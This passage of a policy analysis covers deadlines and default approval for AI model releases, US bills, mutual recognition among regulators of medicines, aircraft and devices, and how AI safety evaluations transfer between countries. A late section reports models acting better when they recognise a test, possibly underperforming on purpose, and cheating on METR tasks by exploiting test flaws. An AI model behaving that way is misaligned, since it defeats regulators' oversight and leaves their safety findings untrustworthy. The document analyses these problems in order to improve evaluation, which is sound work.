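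Each extra day of review also catches fewer hazardous models than the one before. On day 30, one more day of review for every model delays the safe ones by 95 days in total and catches about 0.06 hazardous models, or about 1,700 days of delay per hazardous model caught. By day 90, the figure is about 6,700 days. It doubles every 30 days because review catches half of the remaining hazardous models in that time.

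No single deadline can therefore suit every release. If a hosted model could at worst help with some credit card fraud, catching it might not justify 1,700 days of delay to useful products. Catching published weights that could help someone make a pathogen might easily justify 6,700 days.

Assuming a constant rate makes short reviews look better than they are. If the team needs the first ten days to set up its tools, a 30-day review misses 63% of hazards instead of 50%. And if the tests can't detect the problem in one of the five hazardous models, the regulator will eventually approve that model expressly, so there will be at least one false approval under any rule. The example also leaves out that a real team would mistakenly judge some safe models to be hazardous.

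### Who must act to stop a release

Most American proposals leave a release lawful unless somebody intervenes. They differ in who can intervene and how much the intervener has to prove.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to register a frontier model and give its weights to the NSA at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies that didn't comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The summary mentions no power for the NSA to stop a release, so an agency that wanted to block one would have to rely on another law, such as export controls.

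At the rates in the example above, a 21-day review would miss 62% of hazards. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could easily pay. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes an older Senate bill from Josh Hawley that sets its minimum fine at $1 million a day and would make federal review of the most powerful systems mandatory under the Department of Energy.

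The Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar goes further than Warner's bill. It would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that they were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

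Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four other members on 23 July. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. The commerce secretary could issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). An unfinished test would rarely support such a finding, so under this bill a slow review would usually end in a lawful release.

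Anthropic's draft bill requires even more of the government. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and it must meet the draft's thresholds for damage or casualties. An outside evaluator who saw such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The developer may pay the evaluator if this does not affect the evaluator's independence.

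When the warning comes from an evaluator, three parties must therefore all act to stop the model. If each responded correctly to a real danger 80% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the government would stop only about half of the dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Each stage also protects against wrongly refusing a safe model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models with a letter. Under this draft, it would first have had to convince a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, as does every other developer.

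A dispute under either the Senate draft or Anthropic's could end up before a federal judge. Under the Senate draft, a blocked model presumably stays off the market while the company sues, unless the court suspends the block. Under Anthropic's, the model stays available until the judge orders otherwise. If the case lasts six months, whether the model is available during that time could matter more than the final ruling.

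Amodei himself has since called for regulators to have broader powers. His essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but sets out five principles for legislation. One would require tests and audits by the government or authorised third parties. The authorities could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Another would let them stop a model that had reached a certain level of capability without safety and security standards to match. A regulator could then act on a missing safeguard without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

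The essay also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend this period. If the agency did nothing, the developer could begin when the period ended, so this is a default-grant rule for internal research rather than public release.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At the rates used above, reviewers would miss 72% of hazards if they had 14 days and 25% if they had 60.

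The wait would probably gain much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei, in September, thought could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The forecasting model is speculative, but the reason for the small delay is convincing, since researchers could keep using the previous AI model during the wait. The better argument for the wait is that it gives people time to examine a model before it helps to build another, a stage that approval for public release would not cover.

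Other proposals make a developer wait for explicit approval. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for independent audits that verify a developer's safeguards before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The developer would presumably have to wait for the auditor to finish, even though the auditor might be a private firm. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Congress could prolong that pause by not creating the agency.

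*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require a developer to get a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and another company to get one to build an application on a licensed model. Approval of the application would be automatic if it brought no significant increase in capability, whether or not the regulator had missed a deadline. This is safer than a general rule of approval by default, because the underlying model already has a licence. But somebody has to decide which increases are significant. If the company itself decides, a mistake could put a dangerous application on the market without review.

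| Proposal | Who must act to stop a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act | The summary mentions no blocking power | Release is lawful 21 days after the developer hands over the weights |
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government; the company may then sue | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release goes ahead |
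| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department and a federal judge | Release goes ahead |
| Amodei's essay | A public authority, under a procedure still to be defined | Release goes ahead after mandatory tests; use in AI research starts after 60 to 90 days |
| Cantwell's framework | Nobody; an audit must first verify the safeguards | Release waits |
| ControlAI's licences | Nobody; the regulator must first license the training run | Training waits, though minor applications get automatic approval |
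| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody | Advanced development stays paused |

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

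### Four middle designs

A legislature can specify the conditions under which a regulator's silence counts as approval, rather than approving or refusing every model the regulator fails to decide on.

**Silence after central clearance.** B's silence could count as approval only if the central body had already examined M and cleared it. If that body had taken 90 days, the rate of false approvals in the example would be 0.6 per 100 models whether or not B answered. B's silence would add no risk from the hazards that the central body had tested for. The central body's own silence must never count as clearance, because M could then be approved without anyone having examined it, as polluting activities could in Flanders and Wallonia.

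**Silence for a staged release.** If B has not decided by the deadline, the developer could offer M as a hosted service to a limited number of customers whose identities it had checked. It would need an express decision before opening the service to everyone or publishing the weights. This limits everyday misuse, and B can learn from the first users. It offers less protection against a skilled attacker, who needs only one account. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, a group on the chat platform Discord reportedly gained access on the first day. The limited stage would also need its own deadline, or B could leave M there indefinitely.

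B could extend the deadline once, if it told the developer which test was unfinished and when that test would end. Extensions work best when B uses them selectively. Suppose a quick screening at the start flags four of the five hazardous models and 20 of the 95 safe ones. B reviews the flagged models for 90 days and the rest for 30. It misses 0.5 hazardous models in each group, so one false approval remains.

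The 20 safe models that are flagged each wait an extra 60 days, or 1,200 days in total. That is 800 days of delay for each false approval prevented, compared with about 3,000 when every model waited 90 days. The saving would be smaller if the screening were less accurate, and a regulator afraid of blame might flag every model.

**Referral to a second body.** If B missed its deadline, the file could go to another authority, perhaps in a neighbouring state. If the first team had done its work but failed to decide, a second, equally good team working for 30 days would cut the chance of missing a hazard from 50% to 25%. If the first team had never opened the file, the chance would still be 50%. The law must also specify what happens if the second body is silent too. A frontier model should then remain unapproved, because a second missed deadline adds hardly any evidence that it is safe.

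### Three tests of these designs

B will often stay silent because it has no evaluators and so has nothing to add to the central body's findings on biology or hacking. Central clearance suits this case best, because the people who can test M have done so. But B's silence should not settle local questions. B should keep the power to restrict M later on local grounds, such as safeguards that fail in its language, without reopening the central assessment.

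An extension would do little for B if it has nobody to use the extra time. Referral would help more, provided the second body has evaluators and the developer must give them the same access.

A government shutdown is harder, because the regulator may have no staff at work to refuse a model, ask for more time or send the file elsewhere. The American shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. If a similar one closed B's regulator, a 30-day deadline for a model filed on the first day would expire without any review. The extension fails unless it takes effect automatically by law. A staged release is also risky, since it relies on officials to watch what the first users do.

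B could stop the clock while its regulator is closed, but every developer would then have to wait for politicians to settle a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Keeping a small review team at work would be better, and American law allows this for activities that protect life and property. A central body would not depend on B's budget, so M could still go ahead in B after central clearance. If the shutdown were in State A, though, the central body might lose the evaluators who knew M best, and it should then take longer to decide.

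The third case is a model that changes during review. If the developer retrains M on day 20 of a 30-day period and the earlier tests no longer apply, only ten days remain for testing. The chance of missing a hazard then rises to 79%, the same as when three models share a team. None of the four designs solves this problem by itself. Central clearance could make it worse, because B's silence might approve a version that the central body had never seen.

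Any silent approval should therefore cover only the version submitted for review. The developer could identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the weights file and that changes when the file does. The safeguards need a separate record because some of them run outside the model. Reviewers can also test likely modifications in advance. One reason to do so is that Warner's bill defines a frontier model partly by what it "could be modified to exhibit" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

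Not every change should restart the review period. If every change did, developers would put off repairing a safeguard until after the deadline, when a repair could no longer delay the launch. A change to the weights justifies a new period, while a new filter might need only a few days of retesting. B should have to say quickly which kind of change it thinks it has received, so that it can't use a small repair to restart the review. A developer that doesn't want to wait could withdraw the change and keep the original version under review.

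## When one regulator accepts another's findings

State B has no evaluators of its own, so any informed decision it makes about model M must draw on tests that others ran. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and medical devices have used one another's work for decades. This avoids much duplicated effort, but several countries can then make the same mistake at once.

### From shared reports to recognised decisions

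The usual definitions come from guidance that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued in 2021 for regulators of medicines and other medical products. It describes several ways of working together, which leave each regulator with progressively less to do itself:

1. Regulators share information, such as assessment reports and inspection results, but each carries out its own review.
2. In work-sharing, they divide up a task or do it jointly. One might assess how a medicine is made while another assesses its clinical trials, and each then takes its own decision.
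3. In reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for the decision.
4. In recognition, it accepts the other regulator's decision without any further assessment.

The US National Academies define recognition as the "routine acceptance" of another authority's work and decisions. Under reliance, the second regulator still looks at each case again, however briefly. Recognition usually needs a binding legal basis and evidence that the first regulator's requirements are strict enough to satisfy the second's.

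A regulator that accepts another's findings still checks, at a minimum, that the product is the same one the other regulator assessed, which WHO considers necessary in every case. It may also reassess part of the data or check whether the conclusions hold locally, since a medicine can spoil in a hotter climate or react with other drugs that patients there commonly take.

WHO's definition of recognition concerns decisions, but a country can also recognise a test result or a testing body. Under a 1981 agreement, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept one another's chemical safety studies if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules. Each country still decides what to do about the chemical. Recognising a testing body requires more trust, because it means accepting that body's work on products it has yet to test. Recognising a final decision, as EU states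 normally do for medicines under mutual recognition, also means accepting another country's judgment about how much risk is worth taking.

### The British shortcut for medicines

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run an International Recognition Procedure since January 2024. A company can use it for a medicine already approved by one of seven reference regulators: those of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, and the EU with its close partners, which together count as one.

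Despite its name, the procedure is mostly reliance in WHO's sense. According to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, the agency carries out a targeted assessment of each application and can reject one if the evidence isn't robust enough. It has two routes:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Normally up to 10 years |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
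| Clock stop | None | One, at day 70, for up to 60 days |
| Suitable products | Made by the same process and with no feature that requires route B | Those with such a feature, such as a first-in-class substance or pivotal trials without a comparison group |
| If major objections remain | The case may move to route B | An expert commission advises, and the national 210-day timetable applies |

MHRA revised the guidance in July 2026, adding a section on scope and clarifying how a timetable can be extended.

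The route depends on how much of the evidence is new or uncertain, so the MHRA spends the least time on cases where a second review is least likely to change the decision. How closely the reference regulator's rules match the MHRA's also seems to matter. The head of the procedure told Citeline (*UK's International Recognition Procedure*) that companies using the EU's regulator as their reference can expect approval within 60 days, while others might wait longer. This is presumably because British rules still resemble the EU's.

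Several conditions protect the MHRA from relying on weak work. The reference regulator must have done a full review of its own, so the MHRA won't accept an approval that rests on reliance or recognition. WHO also recommends using the original assessment but allows exceptions. The company must supply every version of the reference regulator's assessment reports and list any differences between the two applications.

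The company must also disclose whether any other reference regulator has refused the medicine or withdrawn its approval, and why. Otherwise, it could rely on the most favourable of the seven regulators' decisions.

### Reviewing cancer drugs in parallel

The FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 to let companies submit new cancer drugs to several countries at about the same time. Australia and Canada took part in the first review, which led to the approval of a treatment for endometrial cancer. Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain have since joined, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis*.

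The agencies read the same application, discuss it in joint meetings and then decide separately. The FDA shares its reviews, which are valuable to a smaller agency. FDA slides list more than 280 full-time oncology staff, including 95 oncologists, who examine the full datasets. FDA officials say the agency does its entire review itself, as usual. In some Orbis cases the FDA has already decided, and the partners only receive its finished reviews, which is closer to ordinary reliance.

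JD Supra reports that Orbis received 60 applications in its first year and produced 38 approvals across the participating countries. Some reviews were presumably still under way, so the agencies did not necessarily refuse the other 22 applications.

Under Orbis, each country judges benefit and risk for itself. The reviews are less independent than the decisions, though, because every agency works from the same trials and partners may read the FDA's analysis before finishing their own. Partners can raise disagreements before the FDA decides, unlike an agency that receives only a finished approval.

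### Certificates for secure computer products

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Countries that belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. The arrangement had 33 participants after Belgium and Jordan joined in December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Both joined as "certificate consuming" members, which accept certificates but don't issue any under the arrangement.

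The standard has seven levels of assurance. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more deeply, not necessarily that the product is more secure. Under the 2000 version of the arrangement, countries recognised certificates up to level 4. The 2014 version lowered the limit to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, the German computer security agency. The 2014 arrangement also covers products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that experts from several countries have written for one type of product.

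The purpose of this apparent retreat was to make evaluations more consistent. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* called for more standardised evaluations with comparable and reproducible results. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgment, so two good laboratories are more likely to disagree. A smaller group of European countries agreed to recognise higher levels for some products, including smart cards, for which their agencies had worked out detailed common methods.

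A participant may decline to recognise a certificate when the product would protect classified information. Governments therefore share the routine work and keep the most sensitive cases for themselves. A government that recognises a certificate accepts only its finding and does not have to buy the product.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed later that month. Under an EU-US agreement, the authority where an aircraft is designed does the main certification. The other authority validates the result by looking closely at novel or critical features and accepting most of the remaining work.

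One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the nose down in certain manoeuvres. It relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. This contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as novel or critical. EASA's selective check therefore depended on others telling it what to check.

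In June 2019 the FAA commissioned an outside review by experts from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities, published that October as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work on it properly, and that Boeing staff who did such work for the FAA had faced "undue pressures" (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019)). Boeing had also withheld key information from regulators and pilots, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). So EASA had accepted an FAA decision that depended heavily on Boeing.

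Other countries had accepted the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX, but they had kept the power to stop flights. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. EASA then insisted on its own assessment. About 20 of its experts worked on it for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

EASA looked beyond the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software and found that a failure in one bundle of wires could also drive the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Simulator tests showed that an emergency procedure for unreliable speed readings gave pilots too much to do, so Boeing had to change the procedure. Even this review was not wholly independent, because EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure after the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

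| Authority | Cleared the aircraft | Days after the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | – |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | 7 |
| Canada | 18 January 2021 | 61 |
| EU | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| United Kingdom | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| Australia | 26 February 2021 | 100 |
| India | 26 August 2021 | 281 |
| China | 2 December 2021 | 379 |

On the day it cleared the Boeing 737 Max, EASA also replaced its March 2019 order against flights by foreign airlines (EASA's *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021)). Britain had just left the EU's aviation system, but its regulator said it had based its decision on EASA's work, according to Which?'s *When will the Boeing 737 Max fly in the UK?* (2021). The regulator was relying on a different authority from the one that had made the original mistake. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023, although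 politics and the pandemic may explain part of the delay.

A full European review in 2017 might not have prevented the crashes. EASA would have started from Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and it would not yet have known where to look, as it did by 2019. But its discovery of the wiring fault suggests that a separate examination can find problems the first one missed, even in a design that had been flying for years.

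### Breast implants and Europe's private certifiers

Before a manufacturer could sell a high-risk medical device in Europe, it needed a certificate from a notified body. Most notified bodies were private companies, each supervised by the state that had appointed it. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body, and the certificate was valid across the European Union. Other states therefore had to accept certificates from bodies they had neither appointed nor inspected.

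In 1997 the German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP later filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. It knew when TÜV would visit and hid the evidence beforehand. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants.

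The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, though they had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. A notified body could therefore do much of what the law required and still miss a determined fraud. Two more notified bodies examining the same documents and making similar visits would probably have missed it too.

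The FDA had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000, because the company wanted American approval for a saline-filled implant. It found serious manufacturing faults and sent PIP a warning letter. The inspection concerned a different product and did not reveal the silicone fraud, but its findings were a good reason to look more closely at the factory. European regulators had no reliable way to ensure that such a warning led to an inspection.

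A 2016 *BMJ* study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. Adjusted for other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

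This difference is substantial, but recognition may not be its only cause. European law also required less clinical evidence than American law for many high-risk devices. And devices that reached the United States first had often been in use there for a while before they arrived in Europe, so their manufacturers could correct early problems. The study supports the view that Europe's system as a whole let more faulty devices through, but it can't show how much of the excess would have disappeared if every state had checked the certificates itself.

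The EU kept medical device certificates valid in every member state but supervised the certifiers, called notified bodies, more closely. Under a regulation that has applied since 2021, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Experts from the Commission and other member states also help to examine a notified body before its home state appoints it. The stricter rules led to a shortage of notified bodies, and the EU had to postpone some deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep existing devices on the market.

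Medical device regulators elsewhere still want more cooperation. IMDRF (2026), a playbook from their international forum, encourages them to set up reliance programmes and is intended to align how they reach decisions.

### How much protection extra reviewers give

Suppose a product with a hidden hazard needs approval in three states, and each state's regulator has a 50% chance of missing the hazard. If all three review the product independently, they all miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If one reviews the product and the other two recognise its finding, the hazard goes unnoticed in all three states 50% of the time.

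Extra reviewers also make it more likely that a sound product will be refused. If three regulators each wrongly refuse 5% of sound products, independently of one another, the chance that at least one refuses a given sound product is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If two of them accept the third's findings, the chance stays at 5%.

The public's protection under these numbers depends on how a refusal in one state affects the others. If the regulators never talk to one another, each state lets in a hazardous product half the time, and its residents gain nothing from the other two reviews. The lower figure of 12.5% helps them only if a discovery in one state stops the product in all three, but a false alarm in one state would then also stop a safe product in all three.

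The table applies these rates to 100 products, five of them hazardous, and adds the option of a majority vote.

| Arrangement | Hazardous products approved everywhere | Sound products refused everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator reviews and two recognise its decision | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Three independent reviews, and any refusal binds all | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Three independent reviews, and the majority decides | 2.5 | 0.7 |

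Compared with recognition, three reviews with a binding refusal prevent about 1.9 false approvals and cause about 8.8 false refusals. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, that is worthwhile if a false approval does at least five times as much harm as a false refusal. This may well be true of a dangerous implant. For a new headache pill much like the existing ones, the delay from a false refusal might matter less, but the hazards of a false approval might also be smaller.

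A majority vote almost eliminates false refusals but catches no more hazards than a single reviewer would, because a team that is alone in finding a hazard is outvoted. It would work better if the regulators shared their evidence before deciding. If they could expose four out of five false alarms by repeating each other's tests, the rule that any one regulator's refusal binds all would stop 2.7 sound products instead of 13.5 and still let through only 0.6 hazardous ones.

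The comparison is somewhat unfair to recognition because it assumes that regulators who skip a review do nothing useful with the time they save. WHO expects them to move staff to other work, such as monitoring products already on sale. They could also lend their reviewers to the first team. If that team kept finding hazards at the same rate, tripling its effort would also cut its chance of missing a hazard to 12.5%.

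### When reviewers share a blind spot

The 12.5% figure is correct only if the three regulators make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they often use the same methods and read the same documents from the company. Suppose a test that all three use cannot detect some hazards. Each regulator still misses half of all hazards, but some of those misses are now shared by all three.

| Share of hazards that the common test can't reveal | Chance that all three regulators miss a hazard |
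|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |

With a blind spot of 40%, for example, each regulator misses one in six of the hazards that the test can reveal. At least one of the three almost always finds such a hazard, but none of them finds anything in the blind spot, so two extra reviews reduce the chance of missing a hazard only from 50% to 40%.

Reading another regulator's report first can have a similar effect, because a reviewer may look for problems in the same places. Suppose one regulator does a full review that misses half the hazards, and two others rely on it and each catch only 20% of the hazards it missed. All three then miss 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of the hazards. The share would be 50% with recognition alone and 12.5% with three independent reviews that each miss half.

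This result is in tension with WHO's advice that regulators adopt common standards and guidelines. WHO's reason is that the more alike their requirements are, the more easily they can use each other's work. But similar methods also make a second review less informative. One solution is for regulators to agree on how they describe a product and report their results, while asking at least one of them to test it in a different way. EASA's review of the 737 MAX worked somewhat like this, since it began with the software that everyone already suspected but soon expanded to the whole flight control system.

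### Where recognition has lasted

The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of their agreement never fully came into operation. They negotiated a new version in 2017. The FDA then assessed the inspectorates of the 28 member states and recognised them in stages, the last in July 2019. Recognition took two decades even though the subject was narrow and the rules on both sides were already similar.

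The *Guidance on good practices for desk assessment of compliance*, also from WHO, lists what an inspectorate needs before it can judge a foreign factory from documents instead of visiting it, including support from senior officials, similar quality systems in the inspectorates, convergent standards, reliable information and mutual trust. Most of these conditions concern the inspectors rather than the factory. Recognition depends on knowing how another authority works, and the PIP case shows the risk of requiring states to accept certifiers they know little about.

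A scheme can last for years without being safe, and nobody seems to have measured how many hazards the British procedure or the Common Criteria arrangement misses. Still, the schemes that last usually cover findings that a second competent team could reproduce, such as a laboratory result or the state of a factory. When Common Criteria members doubted that they could reproduce the deeper evaluations, they narrowed the arrangement instead of abandoning it.

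The accepting regulator also needs to see how the first one reached its conclusion. EASA could not have learned from a certificate alone that the FAA barely understood MCAS. The MHRA reasonably demands every version of the assessment reports, because an early draft may contain an objection that the final report omits. Companies may object to sharing such material, and WHO names confidentiality as a major barrier to reliance.

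Finally, a regulator that accepts foreign work needs the legal power to withdraw its acceptance and enough staff to notice when it should. Europe's aviation authority had kept both, so it could ground the 737 MAX a day before the American regulator did. If a country closes its own technical office because it relies on recognition, it may keep the legal power but will have few people who can tell when to use it.

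## Whether safety evaluations of AI models can be recognised across borders

Recognition has worked best for findings that a second competent team could reproduce, and the results of AI model tests are often not reproducible in this way. Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because they chose different settings. State B therefore needs to know a good deal about how A's evaluators got their results for model M before it can use them.

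### What has to match before a result transfers

Six things have to match:

- the version of the model;
- whether its safeguards were on;
- how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities;
- the tools and computing power it had;
- the scoring rule;
- the threat that the test represents.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, and the model completed three. A later version completed six out of ten. If C refused any model that succeeded in more than half its attempts, the first version would pass and the second would fail, although both had the same name. Ten attempts each are also too few to show that the versions differ in ability. If they were equally good, nine successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time.

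The same version of a model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. Some hosts limit how much text the model can take in, or store its weights less precisely to save money. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, therefore tells evaluators to record the provider as well as the version.

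Whether another jurisdiction can rely on a test also depends on which safeguards were on during it. A test of Claude Fable 5 shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, while a test of Mythos 5, its less protected version, comes closer to showing what someone could do with stolen weights. If A tested M only with its safeguards on, B could use the result to decide on a hosted service but not on publishing the weights, because people who download a model can often remove its safeguards.

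The Amazon researchers succeeded against Fable 5 after two governments had helped to test its safeguards, which shows how much depends on the testers' effort. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "capability elicitation". It includes rewriting the instructions, adjusting settings and giving the model more time to reason. As Luca Righetti argues, a model's failure in a test is reassuring only if the testers did enough of this work.

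ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on puzzles, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare the model with others. A safety regulator might care more about the higher one, since a criminal would use whatever software worked best. A standard setup makes results easier to compare but can understate how dangerous a model is.

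The scoring rule made an even larger difference to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It published three figures, which differ in how it scored runs where the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. Counting these runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The third figure, 71 hours, presumably leaves them out. METR did not consider the figures robust. If A reported only the highest figure and C's law used the scoring rule behind the lowest, C would think M's time horizon was about 24 times as long as its own rule implied.

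Finally, a result applies only to the threat the test represents. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. A regulator can learn nothing about hacking from that score, and not much about whether a model could guide a beginner through a real synthesis.

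### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when something in a task suggests that it is being evaluated. Apollo Research ran into this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested, and warns that a model may notice a test without saying so.

Suppose M leaks private data in 2 of 100 runs in which it remarks on being tested, and in 10 of 100 runs in which it doesn't. The overall rate is 6%, but 10% is a better guide to ordinary use. Even 10% may be too low if M sometimes noticed the test without saying so. If A sent B only the overall figure, B couldn't tell that it probably understates the rate in ordinary use.

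This problem affects findings that a model can do something less. If M completes a simulated attack, it can carry out that attack, whether or not it recognised the test. Findings that a model behaves well are much weaker, and so are findings that it lacks a skill, because it might deliberately underperform. B can therefore rely more safely on A's discovery of a dangerous ability than on A's failure to find one.

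Reusing a test in many countries may make this worse, because descriptions of a popular test spread online and can end up in the next model's training data.

### Early joint tests

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and that autumn they tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both evaluations covered biology, hacking and software development. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests and published the results together, which gave each more evidence than it could have gathered alone. The work did not show whether the two institutes would get the same result from the same test.

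In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The aim was to compare the testers, so they chose well-known tests that were already too easy to reveal much about the model.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the other two got about 95% and 96%. The teams shared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its first result had more than two and a half times as many wrong answers as its second, for the same model.

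The second test asked the model to answer questions about a text and to recognise when the text did not contain the answer. Each institute deliberately wrote its own instructions. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 with the British team's basic instructions. The American team spent more time on the wording and asked the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. Neither score was a mistake, since the British one showed what the model did with little help and the American one came closer to showing what it could do.

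The three teams could find the causes because they exchanged full records and met every week. A regulator that received only the three scores would have seen a disagreement and had no way to resolve it.

### Testing across languages and with agents

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine languages besides English, including French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu.

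The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of private information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The institutes translated 158 English tasks into eight languages and gave them to two models with simulated tools. Human reviewers and two other AI models then judged what the agents had done.

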